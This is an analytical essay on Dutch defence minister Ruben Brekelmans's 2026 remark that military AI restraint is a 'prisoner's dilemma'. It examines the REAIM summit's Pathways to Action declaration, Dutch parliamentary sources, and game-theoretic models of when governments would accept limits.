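# Ruben Brekelmans on the prisoner's dilemma of military AI restraint

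## What Brekelmans said in A Coruña

Since 2023, governments have met at international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to discuss how armed forces should use AI, both in weapons and in much of their other work. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over limits on military AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing restraint whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had accepted it. Restraint here means accepting limits on how a state builds, tests or uses military AI.

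If military AI restraint is a prisoner's dilemma, good intentions will not produce limits. Even a government that would like everyone to accept limits has a reason to refuse them for itself, so persuasion does little until something changes what a government gains by refusing. Governments might refuse for other reasons, though. Reassurance could be enough if they only doubt that others will comply, but it would achieve nothing if they want no limits on anybody.

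Victoria Waldersee (2026) reported the remark for Reuters on 5 February in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. She quotes only the words "prisoner's dilemma" from Brekelmans's description of the dilemma. In her paraphrase, governments are torn between introducing responsible restrictions and "not wanting to limit themselves in comparison with adversaries". "Russia and China are moving very fast," Brekelmans said. In his view, their speed makes it urgent to develop AI and also "increases the urgency to keep working on its responsible use". He added, "The two go hand-in-hand."

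So his exact words are missing for the most important part of the argument. Brekelmans may have meant a prisoner's dilemma in the strict sense, or only that nobody wants to go first. Waldersee's paraphrase fits both. It also doesn't make clear which restrictions he had in mind, or whether "governments" includes those of Russia and China or only the ones that worry about them.

The two halves of what he said are also in some tension. A dilemma implies a conflict between limits and military strength, while "hand-in-hand" implies that they are compatible. Both halves can be true if they concern different limits. A testing requirement may give an army equipment that works better, whereas a ban on a type of weapon takes an option away from it. Or "hand-in-hand" may mean only that both jobs are urgent.

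### The minister and his country

Brekelmans, a member of the right-wing liberal VVD, had been defence minister since July 2024 and spoke in A Coruña as part of an outgoing cabinet. Geert Wilders had pulled the far-right PVV's ministers out of the government in June 2025, and by August only two of the four coalition parties remained, with 32 of the 150 seats in parliament (DutchNews.nl, 2025). The cabinet stayed on through the October election and the long negotiations that followed. Brekelmans also took on the foreign minister's work for a time.

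Brekelmans left the defence ministry less than three weeks after the summit. Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, until then the VVD's leader in parliament, became defence minister on 23 February 2026, according to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Minister of Defence* page. He succeeded her as parliamentary leader, as DutchNews.nl (2026) had reported he would. Both still held their new posts in late November. The Hague Insider's *Defence Minister Yeşilgöz* (2026) describes her answering questions about a Dutch arms company on the 24th, and Dagblad010's *Brekelmans wil 'verdeeldheid in VVD niet aanwakkeren'* (2026) describes him addressing a party congress on the 28th.

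Brekelmans therefore could not commit the next government to anything when he spoke. His remark is still relevant because his party kept the ministry, and he now leads its members in parliament, where the new minority cabinet needs opposition support for its policies.

That Brekelmans represented the Netherlands matters more than the state of its cabinet, because REAIM began as a Dutch and South Korean initiative. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, describes the two countries as co-chairs of the process and credits them with sponsoring the UN General Assembly's 2024 and 2025 resolutions on military AI. Spain's foreign and defence ministries organised the A Coruña summit. It drew over 1,000 people from some 85 delegations, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026),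 an article in the Spanish defence ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa.

Brekelmans's government was one of those that had worked hardest for limits, and it endorsed the summit's declaration, so he was not excusing a Dutch refusal when he explained why governments hesitate to limit themselves. But a sponsor of the process also has a reason to blame a poor result on the structure of the situation, since other possible causes include the text and the diplomacy behind it.

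### What military AI covers

Public argument about military AI tends to focus on autonomous weapons, usually defined as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Most military AI has other uses. The Blueprint for Action, the outcome document from REAIM (2024) in Seoul, lists command and control, intelligence and surveillance, training, information management and logistics alongside military operations.

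Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, Spain's chief of defence staff, told the summit why armed forces want AI. He said sensors now cover the battlefield and produce an enormous amount of data, which armed forces have to combine, analyse and pass to each level of command in near real time. He also expects AI to help predict when equipment will need maintenance, improve simulation for training, and partly make up for a shortage of people, whom he called the hardest resource to acquire.

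Many military AI systems fall between logistics software and autonomous weapons because they advise people who use force. US forces used one, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran during the US-Israeli air strikes of February to April 2026, as Klare reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Other programs recommend courses of action to commanders. Such a system is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person still decides on each attack, but it can still weaken human control, which means people's ability to understand, direct and stop a system that uses force, and their responsibility for what it does. At a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026, many participants warned that these tools speed up decisions in combat and so leave less time for informed judgement. An officer who has seconds to approve each suggestion has only limited control.

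This breadth means that "restrictions" can refer to very different things. A ban on autonomous weapons, a rule that a person must approve every target and a duty to test logistics software before use all limit military AI, but they would affect an army very differently. Klare records proposals in Geneva that ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a simple exchange of information, with no consensus on any of them. *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), an essay published in late November by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that states have yet to agree what outcome they want, either at the UN or in REAIM. They are due to discuss it in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. Governments may therefore face a prisoner's dilemma over some limits but not others.

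### The limits in Pathways to Action

The limits put to governments in A Coruña were those in the summit's non-binding outcome document, Pathways to Action. Countries endorsed it, meaning they gave it their political support, though news reports often say they "signed" it. A state that endorses the document and then ignores it breaks no treaty. The document provides for no inspectors, penalties or deadlines. Several paragraphs refer back to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and binds states whether or not they endorse the document.

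Endorsement still gives a country's parliament and allies a published standard to hold the government to. It also shows where governments stand. RSIS treats the number of endorsers as a "barometer" of how far states support limits on developing and using military AI.

Reuters counted 20 principles. The official text from REAIM has 28 numbered paragraphs, of which the first seven are a preamble and the other 21 are recommendations. (The last of these concerns future summit hosts, which may explain the difference.) They cover law and general practice, measures at national level, measures between states, and work with industry, academia and civil society. The preamble ends with the words "we invite all stakeholders, as applicable", and every recommendation hangs on that verb. The main ones for an army are these:

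| Paragraph | Recommendation | Verb | Room left to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | States and individuals, not machines, answer for decisions | "Ensure" | The obligations are those the state already has under international law |
| 12 | Software that advises on decisions does not replace human judgement | "Emphasise" | The degree of human involvement varies with the context, the task and the system |
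| 13 | Operators and commanders train on a system before operational use | "Ensure" | The state decides what training is "appropriate" |
| 14 | Risk assessment before deployment, with regular updates | "Consider" | The state may consider it and decide against |
| 15 | Robust testing, also as a condition in procurement | "Promote" | Certification only "where appropriate" |
| 16 | Legal review of weapons and methods that use AI | "Conduct" | In line with existing obligations and national law |
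| 18 | Audit trails, documentation and incident reporting | "Maintain" | No stated exception |
| 20 | Clear chains of command and control | "Encourage" | The state designs the chain |
| 23 | Sharing information on national policy and oversight | "Undertake", voluntarily | Only "where consistent with national security" |

The document uses its firmest verbs for measures a state can carry out privately at home, such as legal reviews and record-keeping, and weaker ones for measures that would give other states access. Besides information sharing, paragraph 23 suggests visits to facilities and arrangements for communicating in a crisis, but the visits are subject to the same national security exception, and the crisis arrangements are only something to consider. Under these terms, a government that wanted to know whether an adversary tests its systems properly would learn only what the adversary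 chose to tell it.

No paragraph prohibits a weapon or limits how many systems an army may own. The endorsing states mention autonomous weapons once, in the preamble, where they note the work of a UN expert group on the subject. The paragraph on human judgement requires "appropriate" human involvement, given factors such as the operational context and the fatigue of the people involved, but sets no minimum. Paragraph 11 calls on states to anticipate advances in AI that outpace the methods for checking it, including artificial superintelligence, but doesn't specify what they should do if that happens.

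The Global Commission on REAIM, a body of experts, had proposed stronger limits in a September 2025 report with five core recommendations. According to RSIS, only two of them reached Pathways to Action: tying military AI to law and ethical principles, and adopting national policies that guarantee human responsibility. The drafters left out a permanent forum for dialogue, a central network of experts, and a legally binding agreement to keep decisions on the use of nuclear weapons under human control. RSIS finds the last omission unsurprising, since every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons.

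The restrictions that governments were accepting or declining that week were mostly good practice in engineering, training and command, with wide exceptions. If fear of falling behind an adversary kept governments from endorsing even these, either that fear is powerful or they misjudged how much the text would disadvantage them. If they stayed away for some other reason, we can learn little from the low count about the prisoner's dilemma the minister described.

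### Who endorsed it

On the closing day, 5 February, 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed the document, including Canada, France, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands. (Reuters called this "around a third", though it is 41 per cent.) RSIS counted 40 by 26 February, still fewer than had endorsed the document from either earlier summit. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 but gives no date for the count. The next REAIM summit will be in Nairobi on 14 and 15 April 2027, according to *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*, an October 2026 press release from Kenya's Ministry of Defence.

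The three largest nuclear powers, the United States, China and Russia, have not endorsed the text. France, Britain and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons, have endorsed it.

A country's closeness to danger does not neatly predict whether it is on the list. Finland and Norway are on it, but Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which also border Russia, are not. Ukraine, which has more reason than any of them to fear limiting itself against a Russian army, endorsed the text on the first day. Its endorsement fits poorly with a simple reading of the minister's remark, in which the states under most threat should be the slowest to accept limits. But it is weak evidence against the dilemma itself, because the text has so many exceptions that Ukraine gave up very little by endorsing it.

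## The minister's fuller argument

The interview with Reuters leaves out most of Brekelmans's reasoning. He gave more of it in three Dutch government sources from the same winter: a letter to parliament of 15 December 2025, a committee debate on 28 January 2026 and his own speech at the summit on 5 February. (The letter and the debate are in Dutch, so the quotations from them are translations.)

The phrase "prisoner's dilemma" appears in none of them. But in the debate, eight days before the interview, Brekelmans warned against rules "with which we limit ourselves too much" compared with adversaries. This closely matches Waldersee's paraphrase, so she probably understood him correctly. The "we" also suggests that he was thinking of governments on his own side deciding how far to restrict themselves.

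Brekelmans had already raised this worry at the second REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024. He asked, "How do we deal with the fact that not everyone is complying?" and called it "a complicated dilemma", as Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. The limits he mentioned then were risk assessments, human control and confidence-building measures, which are steps such as sharing information so that states alarm each other less. He gave his answer to the dilemma that same week in a post on X, saying that agreements were necessary "to confront countries that break rules", as quoted in DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024).

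### The letter to parliament

Brekelmans and the foreign minister, Van Weel, signed the Dutch government's letter, *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). They were responding to a motion in which parliament asked the government to keep leading the international discussion and, if possible, achieve international norms.

The ministers write that great powers such as the United States and China are investing heavily in military AI, so it is strategically important that the Netherlands does not fall behind. They see limited prospects for international norms because geopolitical interests diverge. They add that AI is hard to regulate because much of it is dual-use, with both civilian and military purposes, and because new applications arrive so quickly. They promise only "ambitious but feasible" steps.

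In the letter, the ministers name the United States and China, whereas Brekelmans named Russia and China to Reuters. A prisoner's dilemma with Russia would end if both sides reliably accepted limits, but the ministers would still have their reason for developing military AI, because they are also concerned about the Netherlands' position among powers that include its main ally, the United States.

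Some of their reasons for working on rules don't depend on how adversaries behave. They argue that bringing governments and others together builds trust and makes cooperation possible, and that the coordinating role gives the Netherlands more diplomatic and strategic influence. A country can gain these benefits even if Russia ignores the summit.

### The committee debate

On 28 January, six members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, questioned Brekelmans and his state secretary (a junior minister), Tuinman. Most of the session concerned cyber security, according to the official record, *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Erkens, a member of Brekelmans's own party, asked the most pointed question about AI.

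Erkens called the focus on human control praiseworthy but warned against naivety. He said Russia and Ukraine already use AI to steer loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until they find a target) in the last phase of flight, so that electronic jamming cannot stop them. The German company Helsing was warning that swarms able to decide faster than any human might exist within months. Erkens asked whether the Netherlands was needlessly limiting its own companies in work that was going on elsewhere anyway, when countries like Russia would certainly not let such limits slow them down, and whether it could risk falling behind.

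Brekelmans agreed that realism was needed but disputed that Dutch companies were at a disadvantage. He said that no international law deals specifically with military AI, and that the Netherlands did not restrict its companies with specific legislation any more than its adversaries did.

He then argued that rules are needed because governments cannot call each other to account without them. International humanitarian law has general provisions that apply to AI, but governments have not agreed on what exactly they find acceptable. He said adversaries would "undoubtedly" not keep to such an agreement, but other countries could then at least confront them and perhaps impose sanctions. He also said the rules must not restrict the Netherlands so much that it falls behind. He described this as a position between two extremes: countries that find AI scary and want to restrict themselves heavily,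 and countries that would allow everything.

His point about companies makes the dilemma a weaker description of early 2026. If no specific rule was putting Dutch firms at a disadvantage, the disadvantage he feared would come from rules that governments might adopt later. Tuinman told Erkens that, far from holding firms back, the ministry was working hard to help them develop, because the Netherlands had not been very advanced in drone swarms. Neither man took up a complaint from Van Duijvenvoorde, of the party Forum voor Democratie, that the European Union's AI Act slows the private companies on which the armed forces depend. If he is right, the Act already imposes a one-sided limit.

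Tuinman also said that, to stay ahead, armed forces need technology roughly 10 to 15 per cent better than their adversaries', not the very best available. A limit that slowed both sides equally would preserve that margin. Brekelmans worries mostly that a limit could slow only the Netherlands and so shrink it.

Brekelmans explained how he thinks rules come about in response to two follow-up questions. Van Lanschot, of the Christian Democratic CDA, asked whether he was arguing for something like a Geneva Convention on AI. Brekelmans said that further agreements would be very welcome but that governments were not yet that far. Belhirch, the D66 member chairing the session, asked about diplomatic pressure and a timetable. He answered that countries drop out if you go too fast, and that "a small group of progressive countries" can very easily put something on paper that the players who really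 matter then ignore. In his view, a text needs enough support and realism for governments to use it seriously against others.

Lee reported that Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research had given the same warning in Seoul about moving too fast. By the Dutch ministers' count, 61 countries backed the Seoul document, far more than later endorsed Pathways to Action. The drop is consistent with his warning, but it is weak evidence that the drafters went too fast, because much else had changed between the two summits.

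A bigger difficulty is that powerful states will endorse a text more readily if it commits them to little, but other states then have little to confront them with. Pathways to Action already has wide exceptions, yet the United States, China and Russia have not endorsed it.

Dutch ministers have continued to hold that the powerful states must take part. In the December letter, the government said it was important that states which develop or use autonomous weapons support any new mandate for the UN expert group on them. In May 2026, Brekelmans's successor, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, applied this view to military AI more broadly. She wrote in *Vragen van de leden Jagtenberg en El Boujdaini* (2026), a reply to written questions from two members of parliament, that new agreements on military AI can only be effective if the states developing state-of-the-art AI join them.

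### The summit speech

Brekelmans changed his emphasis in A Coruña, where he was speaking to governments that had come to discuss limits. He opened *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM* (Brekelmans, 2026) with Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 drone attack on Russian bombers, as an example of what AI already does in war. He then warned that AI can misidentify targets, amplify errors, make it unclear who is responsible and escalate a situation beyond human control. He did not mention the speed of Russian or Chinese progress.

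He made three demands, concerning trust, knowledge and realism. He said that military AI must be lawful, predictable and understandable, so that soldiers and developers can trust it and states can trust each other. He wanted a strong network of expertise connecting armed forces and ministries with industry, civil society and universities. He also said that "regulation must be practical", because views differ and geopolitics matters.

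An army would benefit from a predictable system whatever its enemy did. This is the best support for Brekelmans's claim to Reuters that development and responsible use "go hand-in-hand". Trust between states is harder to build because no government can create it alone.

Brekelmans was firmest in the speech about human control. He called it "unacceptable" to let machines decide who lives or dies unless people keep "proper human agency and control", and he did not make this limit depend on what adversaries do. A government that reasoned purely from a prisoner's dilemma would refuse every limit that put it at a disadvantage, so Brekelmans apparently wanted to keep this one on other grounds.

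It could also conflict with what he had told parliament. If an enemy gained speed by removing human approval from its targeting, the Netherlands would have to accept some disadvantage or loosen its own control. He had said both that the rules must not make the country fall behind and that a lack of control is unacceptable. Much depends on what he meant by "proper", which he did not define. In the debate he had treated it as an open question, for international agreement, whether and when to require a human in the loop (a person who takes part in the decision to use force). He attributed the question to Van Lanschot, who corrected him, saying it had been a statement. The CDA's position was that there must be a human in the loop.

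The new government has since been clearer on this point. In an August 2026 speech in Rome, *Toespraak staatssecretaris Boswijk bij International Catholic Legislators Network te Rome*, the state secretary for defence, Boswijk (2026), repeated the "unacceptable" sentence and added that the government's position is "to keep human beings in the loop". He also warned that AI can cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to seconds, which is where speed and control would conflict. He echoed the "hand-in-hand" argument by saying that ethics becomes irrelevant without innovation and that innovation becomes dangerous without ethics. The government has therefore continued to make the argument after Brekelmans's term, but its main ambiguity, how much control is enough, remains.

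### The steps of the argument

The argument can be set out in order from these sources, though Brekelmans never presented it as a list and only implied the first step.

| | Claim | Where it comes from | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | All sides would be better off if everyone accepted limits than if nobody did | Implied by "prisoner's dilemma" in the interview | Whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma; Why the United States, China and others did not endorse the declaration |
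| Premise 2 | A side that accepts limits alone loses security | The debate, and the paraphrase in the interview | What the proposed limits would cost an army |
| Premise 3 | Adversaries will not keep to agreed limits | The debate | Whether compliance could be checked and breaches answered |
| Premise 4 | Russia and China are moving fast | The interview | How fast Russia and China are moving |
| Premise 5 | Rules are useful even if adversaries break them, because others can then call them to account | The debate, and his 2024 post on X | Whether compliance could be checked and breaches answered |
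| Conclusion | Develop military AI faster and keep working on rules for it | The interview and the letter | How the Netherlands pursues development and limits together |

Premise 1 has the least support. The dangers in the speech, such as escalation beyond anyone's control, would threaten every side, so there is some reason to think every side could gain from limits. But Brekelmans offered no evidence that Moscow or Beijing sees it that way. By his own account, some countries in the international debate would allow everything. If he described them correctly, those governments want no limits on anybody and are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

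Premises 1 and 2 also fall short of a prisoner's dilemma, because neither includes the condition that a government would refuse limits even if its adversaries were sure to keep them. Brekelmans never said this about the Netherlands, and everything he said is compatible with a government that would happily accept limits if it could trust the other side.

Unlike the other premises, premise 4 doesn't affect the choice in a strict prisoner's dilemma, since refusing restraint is better whether the adversary is fast or slow. But speed does raise the stakes, because an army that stands still loses ground sooner and diplomats have less time before the systems they want to regulate are in use. Brekelmans also made the second point in the debate, when he said that the pace of development is by itself a reason to keep up the pressure for agreements. So premise 4 can support both halves of his conclusion,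 but only if the other premises have already established that each half is worth pursuing.

### Why make rules that adversaries will break?

Premise 3, that adversaries will break any agreement, causes the most trouble because it rules out the outcome in which everyone accepts limits. The Netherlands can then only choose between limiting itself alone and not limiting itself, and by premise 2, limiting itself alone would make it less secure. In a prisoner's dilemma, it therefore has no reason for restraint. Even a more trusting government, which accepts limits when others do, would have no reason for restraint, because it would already know that the others won't accept them. On premises 1 to 4, the sensible policy is to develop faster and stop spending effort on rules.

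Brekelmans's answer is premise 5. He values rules as a standard for holding others to account, so they can be worth having even if the worst offenders ignore them. This argument can be defended in terms of the game. If breaking a rule brings sanctions or diplomatic isolation, refusing restraint becomes less attractive, and if the penalties are severe enough, it stops being the better choice. The penalties would then change the payoffs that create the dilemma, so restraint would not depend on governments acting against their own interests.

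But he also said that adversaries would "undoubtedly" not comply, which means he did not expect the consequences of breaking the rules to be enough to deter them. He may have overstated this. He was answering a member of his own party who had just warned him about naivety, which gave him a reason to sound hard-headed. If he meant only that some adversaries will break some rules some of the time, premise 3 is much weaker and the argument for rules is correspondingly stronger. If he meant the word literally, rules have to bring some benefit other than adversaries' restraint, such as making it easier for allies to agree on sanctions because they can point to a written standard.

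It is also unclear whom the standard would apply to. In Seoul, Brekelmans spoke of countries "not complying" when the immediate issue was that about 30 of those present had not backed the document. China never endorsed Pathways to Action, so other governments can criticise how it uses military AI but cannot accuse it of going back on that text. They can appeal to international humanitarian law, which applies in full to military AI, as Yeşilgöz-Zegerius reminded parliament in her answers of May 2026. Brekelmans would presumably reply that this law is too general to settle whether, say, a given degree of human involvement is enough. He would then need a more specific agreement from the states that matter, which are the states he expects to break it.

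Premise 5 has a further drawback that he did not mention. It gives the Netherlands a reason to want rules, but a government that breaks a rule is in a poor position to confront others about it. The Netherlands would therefore have to keep the rules while its adversaries did not, which is the one-sided restraint he warns against in premise 2. This is worthwhile only if the limits do little to hamper an army, or if calling others to account achieves a lot.

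One reason for rules avoids this problem, though it comes from Boswijk. He told the audience in Rome that he needs a legal framework so that no Dutch soldier who uses a new system is reprimanded because the code was unclear. Soldiers would benefit from that clarity even if every adversary ignored the rules, and the Netherlands could provide much of it through its own regulations. But that benefit wouldn't justify giving up a whole type of weapon, which still makes sense mainly if the other side does the same.

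## Whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma

Two governments can both want limits on military AI, and both fear accepting them alone, without being in a prisoner's dilemma. They are in one only if each would refuse the limits even when sure the other would keep them. A government that would refuse even then would take any reassurance as a sign that its rival is an easy target.

### Four payoffs

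*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) credits the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher with developing the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray.

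For military AI, suppose two rival governments each decide whether to accept a particular limit, without knowing what the other will decide. Each government can end up with one of four payoffs:

- T (temptation): it refuses the limit and its rival accepts.
- R (reward): both accept.
- P (punishment): both refuse.
- S (the "sucker's payoff"): it accepts and its rival refuses.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, as with the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0. Each cell of this table lists government A's payoff first, then government B's.

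| | B accepts limits | B refuses limits |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts limits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A refuses limits | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to accept, it gets 3 by accepting and 4 by refusing. If it expects B to refuse, it gets 0 by accepting and 2 by refusing. A does better by refusing whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 if both had accepted. Promises don't help, because each government still gains by breaking its promise.

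The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these payoffs. Their order determines which game the governments are playing, and their sizes affect only the thresholds calculated below.

Brekelmans's first two premises give two of the comparisons in that order, R larger than P and P larger than S. The comparison between T and R is missing. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is larger than R, meaning that a government would rather have an advantage over a restrained rival than have both sides keep to limits.

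In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis treated this as a difference in motive. States in a prisoner's dilemma have both offensive and defensive reasons to refuse to cooperate, while states in a stag hunt have only defensive ones. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a rabbit. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and leaves only for fear that someone else will. If a minister says that governments face a prisoner's dilemma and means it strictly, he is therefore saying that they would exploit a rival's restraint if they could, though Brekelmans would presumably deny this about his own government.

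### Accidents that hit the side that refuses

An army that refuses limits can also hurt itself. If it skips testing, its systems may shoot at its own aircraft or fail in the middle of an operation. If c is the expected loss from such accidents to a government that refuses, then T and P, the payoffs for refusing, each fall by c, while R and S stay at 3 and 0.

| c | T − c | R | P − c | S | Game | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint to pay |
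|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 1.2 | 2.8 | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | Stag hunt | 80% |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | Stag hunt | 50% |
| 1.8 | 2.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0 | Stag hunt | 20% |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | Restraint is best regardless | None |

If c is below 1, a government still does better by refusing limits, whatever its rival does. If c is between 1 and 2, it does better by accepting limits if its rival accepts them, because 4 − c is less than 3, but by refusing if its rival refuses. This makes the game a stag hunt. If c is above 2, a government does better by accepting limits even if its rival refuses them.

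The last column comes from comparing average payoffs. If c = 1.5 and the rival shows restraint with probability q, accepting limits brings an average of 3q, since it brings 3 if the rival shows restraint and 0 otherwise. Refusing brings 2.5 if the rival shows restraint and 0.5 otherwise, which averages 2q + 0.5. Accepting is therefore at least as good as refusing when q is at least 0.5. For any c between 1 and 2, the required probability is 2 − c.

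In a single round of the game, a perfect inspection system with no penalties attached would therefore be enough if c were 1.2, but would achieve nothing if c were 0.9. Estimating c for a given limit requires evidence about testing, accidents and the military disadvantage of restraint, which the next section examines.

Unlike c, harm to civilians abroad or to third states doesn't change a government's payoffs if the government ignores it. If refusal does damage worth 1.5 to such people, the government's payoffs remain 4, 3, 2 and 0, and it still refuses. The harm affects its choice only when voters, allies or courts penalise it. Sanctions would lower the payoff from refusal just as c does. A penalty worth more than 1 would turn the dilemma into a stag hunt, and one worth more than 2 would make restraint the better choice whatever the other side does. Calling rule-breakers to account, Brekelmans's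 fifth premise, would have to impose penalties this large to change an adversary's behaviour.

Escalation is different again because it harms both sides even if only one refused limits. Abraham and colleagues include a shared harm of this kind in their model of two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In the numbers used here, a shared harm would also lower S, from 0 to −c. If the rival refused limits, refusing too would then always be better by 2, however large the harm, so restraint could never be the best response to both of the rival's choices. At c = 1.5, a country would need to be 80% confident of the rival's restraint for its own to be worthwhile, compared with 50% when the harm falls only on the side that refuses. Escalation beyond human control, the danger that sounds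 gravest in Brekelmans's summit speech, therefore gives a country good reason to seek an agreement but little reason to restrain itself first.

If the danger arises only when both sides refuse restraint, for example because two automated forces react to each other, then only P, the payoff for mutual refusal, falls. If P falls below S, the payoff for showing restraint alone, the game becomes chicken, in which mutual refusal is the worst result for everyone and each side tries to make the other give way. As Jervis points out, a state in that position wants to convince its adversary that it will stand firm. Governments would then benefit from looking reckless about military AI.

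### When a government wants no limits on anyone

If c is 0 again and R falls to 1.5 for government A only, A prefers no limits on either side to limits on both, so the game is a deadlock.

| | B accepts limits | B refuses limits |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts limits | 1.5, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A refuses limits | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both governments still refuse, and both still get 2. Their behaviour is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, so one can't tell from the low number of endorsements in A Coruña which game they were playing.

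Governments in a prisoner's dilemma and deadlocked governments would respond differently to an offer of enforcement. Suppose a proposed treaty has reliable inspection and a penalty of 1.5 for breaking its limits. Two governments in a prisoner's dilemma should both welcome it. Each gets 3 if both comply, compared with 2.5 for cheating on a partner that complies and 2 without a treaty. A deadlocked government would cheat under the same treaty, because it would get 2.5 by cheating on a partner that complies and only 1.5 by complying too. Only a penalty of more than 2.5 would stop it, and it would have no reason to agree to one, because it is worse off when everyone complies than when there is no treaty.

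Unequal positions can produce a deadlock. A government that is ahead may prefer open competition because it expects to win, and one that is behind may see a limit as a way to freeze the gap. Salib (2026) writes in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow its AI development on terms that keep it permanently in second place. He is writing about AI development in general, but the same problem arises with any military limit that locks in an existing lead. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view, quoted in Lawfare, that "speed wins" in military AI would fit either a deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma.

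### Repeated play

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so a breach today can leave a government worse off later. Suppose both accept limits at the start, with c = 0, so that each round on its own is a prisoner's dilemma. If one side cheats, the other discovers it after k rounds and then refuses limits for good. The cheater receives 4 in each of those k rounds and 2 in every later round, whereas it would have received 3 in every round if it had kept the agreement.

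Whether cheating pays depends on how much the government cares about the future. The discount factor, written δ, is the value it puts on a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now, and it lies between 0 and 1. It also covers the chance that the relationship breaks down before the next round arrives. Spread over all rounds with these weights, cheating is worth an average of T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ per round, and keeping the agreement is worth R. Cooperation therefore holds when

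$$\delta^k \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{4-3}{4-2} = 0.5$$

| Rounds before the other side responds (k) | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

If a round lasts a year and a breach is discovered within one round, even a fairly short-sighted government has reason to comply. If discovery takes four years, a government has reason to comply only if it values next year's result at 84% or more of this year's. A government that sees a 20% chance each year of the agreement collapsing anyway would fall below that threshold, however patient it was otherwise. Detection time therefore matters a great deal, and it may be long for software, as a later section discusses.

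Even an accident cost too small to change the single-round game makes restraint easier to sustain here. With c = 0.5, the right-hand side of the formula falls to 0.25, and the discount factor needed for k = 4 falls from 0.84 to 0.71. So better evidence about accidents can partly substitute for quicker detection, and vice versa.

Abraham and colleagues note that repetition does not sustain cooperation if both sides know which round is the last. Neither has anything to lose by refusing to cooperate in that round, so neither can be punished for refusing in the one before, and so on back to the first. They also treat the arrival of AGI as the end of the game, after which no punishment is possible. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that repeated play,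 decisive new weapons and the option of striking first each strengthen the incentives to compete.

Competition in the kind of military AI that REAIM deals with has no obvious last round. One army fields a better drone, the other adapts, and both have to decide again what to build and how to use it. A repeated prisoner's dilemma therefore describes this competition better than it describes a race to AGI. The main exception is a war that one side loses before it discovers that the other has abandoned restraint.

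Jervis also suggests using repetition by breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones. Each side can then see whether the other has kept its part before going further, and loses little if the other hasn't. For instance, the two sides could exchange testing procedures before they exchanged test results, and well before either gave up a weapon.

### The security dilemma

States can end up arming against each other even if none of them wants to exploit anyone. Jervis called this the security dilemma. Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. His example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed it to keep shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. The British complained that Germany's new fleet could only be meant for attack, and often overlooked that the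 Germans had reason to fear the British navy.

How badly states suffer from this depends partly on whether they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can arm itself without alarming its neighbours, and a ban on offensive weapons is an obvious agreement to seek. Diplomats spent much of the disarmament talks between the world wars trying to distinguish the two. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought this was hopeless, because whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis is less pessimistic, since fortifications cannot occupy enemy land and most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. But he also notes that some weapons are hard to classify. Anti-aircraft weapons look defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without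 air defences covering the battlefield.

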